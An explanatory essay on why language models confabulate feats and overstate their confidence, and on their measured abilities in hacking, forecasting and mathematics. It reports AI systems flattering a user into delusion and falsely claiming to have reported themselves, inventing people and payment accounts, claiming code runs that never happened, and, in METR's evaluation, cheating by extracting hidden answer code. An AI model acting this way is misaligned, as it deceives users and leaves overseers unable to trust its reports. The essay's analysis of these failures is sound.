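*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, argues that the usual training and tests push a model towards guessing even if it has some signal that it doesn't know the answer. The argument has two parts, one about learning from text and one about grading.

The first part shows that errors arise even if every statement in the training text is true. For example, a model learns that biographies often give a birthday, but if a person's birthday isn't in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Like the safecracking model with its combinations, it will write a date anyway, usually a wrong one.

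Kalai and colleagues make this general by comparing writing with an easier task. Mix true statements equally with random, plausible false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to classify each as valid or not. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. With V for the number of valid statements, they prove that:

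rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Ordinary training on text tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each right date has many wrong ones. So a calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

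For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to keep seeing new ones. Similarly, a model that has seen many facts only once will probably be asked about facts it has never seen.

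A made-up customer's bank balance is an extreme case, because it appears nowhere in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect the false statements in real training text to raise the error rate further.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that not every language system has to make things up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it would be a poor predictor of ordinary text. Later training could in principle teach a chat model to abstain too. The paper argues that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

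Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, compared with 0 if it abstains. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the expected score for guessing becomes 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so abstaining is better. The table extends this to other levels of confidence and to a harsher penalty.

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, errors lose 1 point | Guess, errors lose 9 points | Abstain |
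|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that graders should deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. If p is the chance of being right, a guess has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

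"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which graded answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. A fix that fails the software's tests scores zero, and so does an honest report that the model couldn't find a fix.

This qualifies Leo Gao's expectation that reinforcement learning would favour calibration. Under right-or-wrong grading, a confident mistake scores no worse than silence, so outcome training can make a model better at a task without making it more likely to admit failure. The proof doesn't show how much of the bluffing in current models comes from this incentive, which is an empirical question. Imitating an ideal expert, who never needs to say "I don't know", would also produce some of it.

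### Predictions against results

Researchers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed and compare its prediction with the result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with 1,140 short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. A model that gives 90% to tasks it solves half the time and 70% to tasks it almost never solves is badly calibrated, but its predictions still show which tasks are harder.

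The researchers then offered each model nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. Each model could see the results of its earlier attempts, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve about half. A perfect predictor would have accepted only that half. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about the right number, so it made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time. Their decisions were mostly sensible given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that the overconfidence wasn't just in how they worded their answers.

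Models didn't reliably become less overconfident as they got further into a task. On longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found large gaps in newer models on 100 difficult software repairs. After one copy of a model wrote a repair, another copy estimated the chance that the repair worked. The second copy could read the code but not run it.

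| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work may have made the predictions less useful. All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before anyone had attempted the repair, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One model initially gave a repair a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. A confabulated feat could convince a reviewer in the same way, by including the kind of detail a real success would have.

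Partway through the work, GPT and Claude usually became less confident, but by about as much on repairs that later succeeded as on those that failed. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the repair was correct. GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, while Gemini's and Claude's fell more on the failed repairs. That difference may reflect better judgement, but with only 100 tasks it could also be chance.

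In October 2026, *Blind Spots* still found overconfidence when it asked small and large models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before acting. On one set of tasks, predicted success rates exceeded actual ones by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

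A model's rating of its own general skill at a kind of task also seems to be a poor guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found such ratings comparatively unreliable. The models' probabilities on individual cases were often badly calibrated, but in many tasks the more extreme ones were more likely to be right. A user could therefore learn something from an unusually confident prediction without taking the percentage literally.

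None of these studies told the model to play a genius. Xu and colleagues found that an expert role raised confidence without raising accuracy, so a boastful character would probably widen the gap between the two.

Training on real results can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a model when its stated confidence matched whether it went on to complete a task. In a text-based household simulation, the model got better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate didn't drop. The clearest results came from two text-based environments and a fairly small model, and a test on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive. The model also mainly got better at telling hard tasks from easy ones. There was much less evidence that it could tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A hacking agent trained this way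 might learn that it rarely gets into banks but still be unable to tell whether a particular attempt worked.

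## What happens when a user takes the performance for a report?

A user who asks for a heist scene knows that the bank isn't real. Problems arise when somebody asks a serious question, or gradually stops treating a conversation as a game, and the model responds with an invented feat. The best-documented cases show how this happens, but they involve models released between 2023 and 2025, so they can't be used to estimate how often current models do it.

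### A theorem made to order

The blog post *Models not making it clear when they’re roleplaying* describes an exchange with Gemini 3, a Google model, about the Gershgorin disc theorem. The theorem roughly locates a matrix's eigenvalues, the numbers by which the matrix stretches certain vectors. Each row gives a disc centred on its diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc. For the matrix with rows (10, 1) and (2, 5), the discs have centres 10 and 5 and radii 1 and 2, and the eigenvalues are about 10.37 and 4.63.

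The user's friend complained that the theorem doesn't work over finite fields. These are number systems with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by 5, where 4 + 1 = 0. They have no natural notion of size, so it isn't clear what a disc would be. The conversation then went as follows:

1. The user asked Gemini to generalise the theorem to finite fields. It replied that there was no direct analogue, because these fields have no natural distance.
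2. The user suggested Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two vectors differ. Gemini apologised for overlooking it but maintained that there was still no direct analogue. This was sensible. Between two single numbers, Hamming distance only shows whether they are equal, so a disc of radius 1 would already contain the whole field.
3. The user told Gemini to come up with a theorem anyway and "invent your own norm if you have to!" (A norm is a measure of size.) Gemini answered "Challenge accepted" and produced a "Combinatorial Gershgorin Theorem" that made no sense.
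4. The user twice pointed out an elementary mistake, and each time Gemini wrote a new nonsense theorem. Before the third, it called its previous attempt a "math hallucination", then announced "the real generalization".
5. The user asked it to use this theorem to prove that P = BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a practical amount of time, roughly speaking, and BPP is the class it can solve that fast if it may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. Nobody knows whether they are the same. Gemini wrote a proof.
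6. Asked for more, Gemini "proved" that a much larger class, the polynomial hierarchy, also equals P. This would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.
7. Finally, the user asked for a proof that P does not equal BPP. Gemini wrote that too, using the same framework, and credited "the beauty of flexible mathematical definitions".

The user never mentioned role-play, and Gemini never said it had started role-playing. A commenter replied that the user had in effect asked for role-play, because he or she rejected Gemini's gentle explanation that the task was impossible and left it free to make something up. The commenter added that models are eager to please, so a refusal like Gemini's should have been a strong warning. The author answered that the danger was for people who know less about language models and can't tell which requests are impossible. The commenter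 agreed, but said that users who want help with their own theories of physics typically push models the same way.

The commenter is probably right about why Gemini stopped refusing. But "invent your own norm" isn't a request for fiction, because mathematicians do invent norms and then have to prove that they behave as norms should. A user could reasonably expect either a definition that works or another refusal.

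The author was provoking Gemini on purpose and recognised the nonsense, so nobody was misled. The author inferred the role-play partly from the change in Gemini's tone, and the nonsense could have been ordinary error. But Gemini had given the right answer twice before it started inventing theorems, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of knowledge.

### Allan Brooks and the end of encryption

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT some questions about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he came to believe over the next three weeks that he had discovered a new mathematics.

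Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT compared him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and named the theory "chronoarithmics". When he said that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. It then claimed that the theory had broken modern cryptography and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May, nine days after the first question, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. He also told cryptography experts that his system had breached encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

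None of this was true. Brooks hadn't asked for role-play either. On 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was "stuck in some role-playing loop", and it replied, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." He also asked repeatedly whether he sounded crazy, and it kept telling him he didn't.

A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped Brooks, but not the first time he tried it. When he described the theory, Gemini answered that he would be a modern-day Einstein if chronoarithmics were viable. He found this encouraging, even though it was only conditional. On 24 May he started a new chat with Gemini and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be incorrect. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. He spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

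Gemini based its judgment on how rare such discoveries are and what chatbots can do, apparently without checking any mathematics. That was enough to answer the question once Brooks asked it neutrally.

Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review (Nolan, 2025). *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* covers an analysis of the transcript by Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. Adler knew that ChatGPT had no such ability, but it was so insistent that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added one. He had to ask the company, which confirmed that it hadn't.

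According to Michigan Public (2026), Brooks had no history of mental health problems, but he had suicidal thoughts after learning the truth and is now in therapy. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, and Milton reports that the company hadn't filed a defence by March 2026. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

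### A spy, a shopkeeper and a programmer

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a journalist that it had watched its developers through their laptop webcams and could hack their devices without anyone noticing. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) published the exchange. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) added that Bing "almost certainly can't do this". Microsoft's statement said that an early preview could give unexpected or inaccurate answers, but didn't address the webcams.

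Accounts differ on whether the journalist had asked for fiction. Tangermann, in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*, reports that the journalist asked for a "juicy story", whereas *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, says the journalist asked for inside gossip about Microsoft. A "juicy story" could mean a tale or gossip, and the chatbot's answer would suit either. The Verge acknowledged that its journalist had steered the conversation, and noted that Bing's training text included science fiction about rogue AI. The journalist wasn't fooled, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the answer might have been.

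In an Anthropic experiment, a model running a shop gave a longer performance that nobody had asked for. *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius could search the web, set prices and message customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

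On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

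Claudius's instructions included the line "You are a digital agent", but they also described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", which would suit a human shopkeeper just as well. A model that filled in the rest of the character from human text might easily give it a human body and a blazer. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode.

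The claim about the blazer was harmless, but Claudius also invented a Venmo account and for a time told customers to send payments there. Customers had much less reason to doubt the payment details than the claim about the blazer.

Transluce, an AI research lab, reported in April 2025 on o3, the model that claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The pre-release version had no tool for running code, and when users challenged its claims, it made up elaborate justifications. Users have particular reason to believe such a claim because running code is ordinary for an assistant, and many versions of ChatGPT can do it.

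Agents that can send messages can pass made-up claims on to strangers. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of AI agents that emailed charities to promote a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

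### What let the claims stand

Brooks had no effective outside check for most of the three weeks, because almost none of the experts he wrote to replied. He also rewarded each larger claim with more questions and more of his time. Nothing in the text showed where help with mathematics ended and a story about a genius began. The chat had also become a long document in which Brooks was always right, and self-delusion would tend to keep it that way.

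The other cases only partly match this. Bing's user also steered towards the dramatic, and Gemini's user kept asking for bigger results, but Anthropic's employees challenged Claudius almost immediately, and its behaviour got worse before it improved. So encouragement from a user isn't necessary. The only thing all these cases share is that nothing marked the difference between play and report.

Even an apparent confession didn't always end the performance. Gemini admitted to a hallucination and then presented another one as the real theorem. ChatGPT apologised to Brooks and then pretended to report itself. Claudius recovered after describing a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. A model is likely to write "You're right, I made that up" after an accusation, but that doesn't mean its next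 sentence is true.

Published cases are also probably unrepresentative. They come to light when somebody discovers that the feat was false, so we don't hear about users who still believe the feat they saw was real. One man, James, was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and, according to Michigan Public, realised that the same thing had happened to him.

### Marking where the play begins

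According to the Gemini post, models should make it clearer when they are role-playing, and this would take little effort. Gemini could have written, "There is still no such theorem, so what follows is invented." It had just explained why there was no direct analogue, so it had the information to say this. Getting Claudius to label its claims as invented would be harder, because it showed no sign of treating them as play.

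The evidence that labels help is indirect. Lampinen and colleagues found a weaker effect for clearly presented fiction, which suggests that declaring the fiction early helps. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compared ways to make models more honest when they generate statements they believe to be false. Training on general examples that discourage deception worked best, along with prompts that encourage honesty. But these methods may not help when the model doesn't represent a feat as false. The researchers also mention that making a model honest could lead it to refuse harmless fictional role-play.

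Asking the model whether it is playing is not a good substitute, as Brooks found. The model answers within the same conversation, where a denial fits well into a story about a misunderstood genius. It is better to ask in a new conversation that carries nothing over from the old one. OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT remember details from earlier chats, so a user may need to turn that feature off or try a different chatbot. Asking "How likely is it that this is wrong?" is a better way to get an assessment than asking "What would it mean if this were right?", which invites more praise.

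Companies can also interrupt the performance. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* lists Adler's proposals, which include nudging users towards new chats, being honest about what a model can do, and using classifiers, programs that label text automatically, to find problems. Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. According to Milton, they labelled 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was. The classifiers could therefore have flagged this conversation, but Adler already knew it had gone wrong when he chose it, so his test doesn't show how many harmless conversations they would also flag.

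Newer models may be less likely to go along with a user's delusions. By OpenAI's own figures, its later changes to GPT-5 cut inappropriate responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. *You’re Not Crazy*, a psychiatric case report, describes a patient who went back to ChatGPT after treatment for delusions and found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than the version she had used before. Neither finding shows whether the model has stopped inventing feats for users who aren't in distress.

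### Asking for the product and testing it

Testing what a model has made is usually easier than working out whether it is sincere. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man, identified as Michael, who asked for a second opinion on a programming project he had built with ChatGPT. A friend tried some of the code and found that it either didn't run correctly or did nothing. Joe Alary, another person in Milton's article, spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment over five months while a chatbot persuaded him that he was close to a grand theory of physics. He learned the truth when programmers he had hired to build on his work saw that there was nothing there. Both checks required someone with the right skills, and Alary's came very late.

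For each kind of claim, a user can ask for something that a false claim is unlikely to survive:

| Claim | What to ask for | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have broken this encryption." | The text of a message that somebody else encrypted | The person who encrypted it |
| "I ran the code and it passed." | The code and the tests | Anyone who runs both on their own computer |
| "I have proved the theorem." | A proof in a formal language | A proof checker, and an expert who reads the statement |
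| "I have reported this to the company." | Confirmation from the company | Staff whom the user contacts separately |
| "I delivered your order." | The order | The customer, by looking in the fridge |

The encryption test would have been easy for Brooks to run. A friend could have picked ten words at random from a list of 2,000, encrypted them with ordinary software and sent him the result. Since there are 2,000¹⁰ possible messages, a guess would be right about once in 10³³ tries. If chronoarithmics had recovered the words, the friend would have known at once, without understanding the theory. One cryptography expert did send Brooks puzzles to crack, but then stopped replying.

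Running code isn't enough to check a model's claims if the model also designs the test. ChatGPT wrote Python programs that Brooks ran for hours on his old laptop without knowing what they did. Running them made the work feel real, and ChatGPT told him that the programs had tested the discoveries against real benchmarks. A useful test needs an answer that the model doesn't control, such as the friend's ten words. If the model claims to have run the code itself, a developer can check the log of its tool calls, which would have no entry for an invented run.

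A sound proof checker could not accept both of Gemini's proofs about P and BPP, because their conclusions contradict each other, and it would very likely reject both. But the user has to run the checker, because a model can falsely claim that the checker accepted its proof.

A user without a proof checker can use the test from the Gemini post and ask the model to prove the opposite. If it does so by the same method, the method is worthless, and the user can see that without following any of the steps. A refusal shows much less, because the model may just be sticking to the side it took first.

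## Which claimed feats can models now perform, and how did they learn to?

By late 2026, AI systems had performed a checkable version of each of the three feats. They had taken over small simulated company networks, matched the best human forecasters on one benchmark, and written proofs of new theorems. But they failed much more often than fictional hackers, seers and geniuses do.

### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which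 no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The attacks begin after somebody has already gained access, roughly the point where the film hacker says "I'm in". The networks are small, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well models would do against real, defended systems.

Other tests do cover finding a way in. In AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, as with the secret string on the practice server, the attacker has to exploit a weakness and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a harder set of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular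 is a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable hacker fairly reliable. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 94% chance that at least one works. But a real attacker might not get three attempts, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

### Prediction

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in mid-2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median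 on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

"Indistinguishable" means the data don't show a difference, which is weaker than showing there isn't one. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them to compare people with newer systems.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* attacks the comparison on these grounds and others. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are strong:

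- The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better.
- Some systems may be copying. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and the institute's announcement doesn't address whether the new leaders do the same.
- Metaculus reports that its professional forecasters have beaten the models in every quarterly competition by a large margin.

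The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took a middle position in July 2026, estimating that the very best people were still slightly ahead and expecting models to catch up in about six months. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence until the institute has results from its new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026.

Even a model that clearly matched superforecasters would be far from perfect at prediction. In an earlier comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A forecaster who gave every favoured outcome a 91% chance, and was wrong on about one question in eleven, would score about 0.08.

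### Mathematical discovery

According to *AI in math*, from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026. But Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, grades final answers, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model can write a sound proof.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a more direct test. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. That is faster than a fictional genius who solves a problem overnight, but the model produced only about one group of results for every eleven problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked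 OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a formal language whose proofs software can check, according to the repository's notes cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The rest depend on human readers or other AI systems to find any mistakes.

Readers soon found errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts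 to be correct or fixable. He worried about the unformalised proofs, which were the majority, and expected some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checking system, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. So the model had often given a faulty argument for a true result. In a separate case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

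A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, as long as it proves what the paper claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It gave both a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* found that the two don't match and concluded that the Lean code can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. At one point, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

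OpenAI also says that a model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, so mathematicians outside the committee can't check it yet.

The Navier–Stokes work took much more effort than a genius in a film needs. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the agents took about 88 hours and used 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI had agents working on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and more than half of the tokens went to those.

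### The claims came first

In mathematics, models confidently claimed success before they could achieve it. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs and are worth seven points each. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs.

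The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, though in two of the 264 attempts o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The average scores, out of 42, were very low. Petrov and colleagues also had models grade the same proofs, giving them a correct solution and the grading scheme.

| Model | Score from human graders | Score from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
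| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

Some proofs treated a crucial step as trivial, and others generalized from a few small cases to all of them, like the fictional student's proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Petrov and colleagues note that people usually know whether they have solved an olympiad problem.

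A few months later, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). OpenAI organised the test itself and the problems were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large to attribute to the choice of olympiad.

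The gap then reappeared on harder problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research-level problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, but that experts had persuaded it that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong. A claim of success was better evidence than it had been a year earlier, but readers still had to check the proof.

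### Attempt, check, reward, update

Outcome training offers an explanation of how competence could catch up with the claims. It repeats four steps:

1. **Attempt.** The model writes several solutions to a problem. Because it draws each token at random from its probabilities, the solutions differ.
2. **Check.** A program compares each final answer with a key, runs the code against tests, or passes the proof to a proof checker.
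3. **Reward.** In the simplest version, an attempt that passes gets 1 and an attempt that fails gets 0.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network so that the text of the successful attempts becomes more probable and the text of the failures less so.

One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Outcome training therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which it can usually do after learning to imitate human text.

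For example, suppose a model has two ways of answering a type of problem. In 10% of its attempts it works through the cases, and half of those answers are right. In the other 90% it writes something that only resembles a solution, and 5% of those answers are right. It ends every answer with "this completes the solution".

Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 careful ones and 45 superficial ones pass. In a simplified version of the update, the model learns to reproduce the mix of methods among its successes, so it now works through the cases 53% of the time, and 92% of the time after another round. Its success rate rises from 9.5% to 29% and then to 46%, while it claims success every time throughout.

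Stories about safecrackers can't teach a model to tell a good attempt from a bad one, because every number in them opens the safe. A real check gives different results for different attempts, and the model learns from the difference. Retraining on real outcomes taught Douglas and colleagues' padlock model how often it failed. Outcome training also changes what a model tries and, unlike a persona prompt, changes the network.

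The model has to learn something that carries over to new problems, since a reward for opening one safe with 472 wouldn't help it open the next. Mathematics and programming suit this training well because a proof can pass or fail a test and a program can run, as TechSpot notes in its report on the Navier–Stokes claim. Forecasts have definite outcomes too, but a developer has to wait for them or use past questions whose answers the model may have seen.

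### How much of the improvement comes from outcome training?

Petrov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The models were already very good at competitions that mark only the final answer, which is what outcome training usually rewarded, but they were poor at proofs. Many also boxed a final answer when the problem didn't call for one, a habit Petrov and colleagues trace to this training. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number was a solution to one problem, then boxed only the number 2.

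But developers changed several things at once. OpenAI credited its olympiad result to advances in reinforcement learning and to using a lot of computation while the model answered, and it didn't disclose the model's design or training data. AISI expects recent models' results on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens per attempt, without further training. Cassi AI's forecasting system also uses searches and several models. Epoch AI found that Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Software can be checked with tests too, so checkable answers can't be the whole explanation.

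To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers would need to start with copies of one network, give only some of them outcome rewards, and keep the data, tools and computing the same. None of the comparisons above does this, so they support the claim that outcome training helped but don't show how much.

### When the check is weak

Outcome training rewards whatever passes the check, so a poor check can reward a confabulated feat. A model trained on the marks in the o3-mini column of the olympiad table would have earned nearly half of the available points for o3-mini's own proofs, which human graders thought almost worthless. Good checks can also be scarce. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes open-source models, reports that most of its scientific tasks can be checked with a test, a numerical answer or a metric, but that few research-level mathematics problems have a reliable check.

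Suppose the model in the earlier example has a third method, copying the answer key, which always passes. It starts out using this method in only 1% of attempts, taken from the superficial method's share. Under the same simplified update, it would cheat in about three quarters of its attempts after five rounds. Its recorded success rate would be higher than that of a model that worked through every case, but it would do much worse on a problem with no answer key.

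METR (2026), a research non-profit, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

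| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also doesn't say that outcome training caused the cheating, and it thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

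## Do superhuman characters raise the ceiling on an imitation learner?

Outcome training can make a model more capable than the people whose text it learned from, because it rewards whatever works. A model that only imitates text gets no such reward. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects the common view that a model can't get smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text. Some people also argue, for a similar reason, that a pure imitator would be safe.

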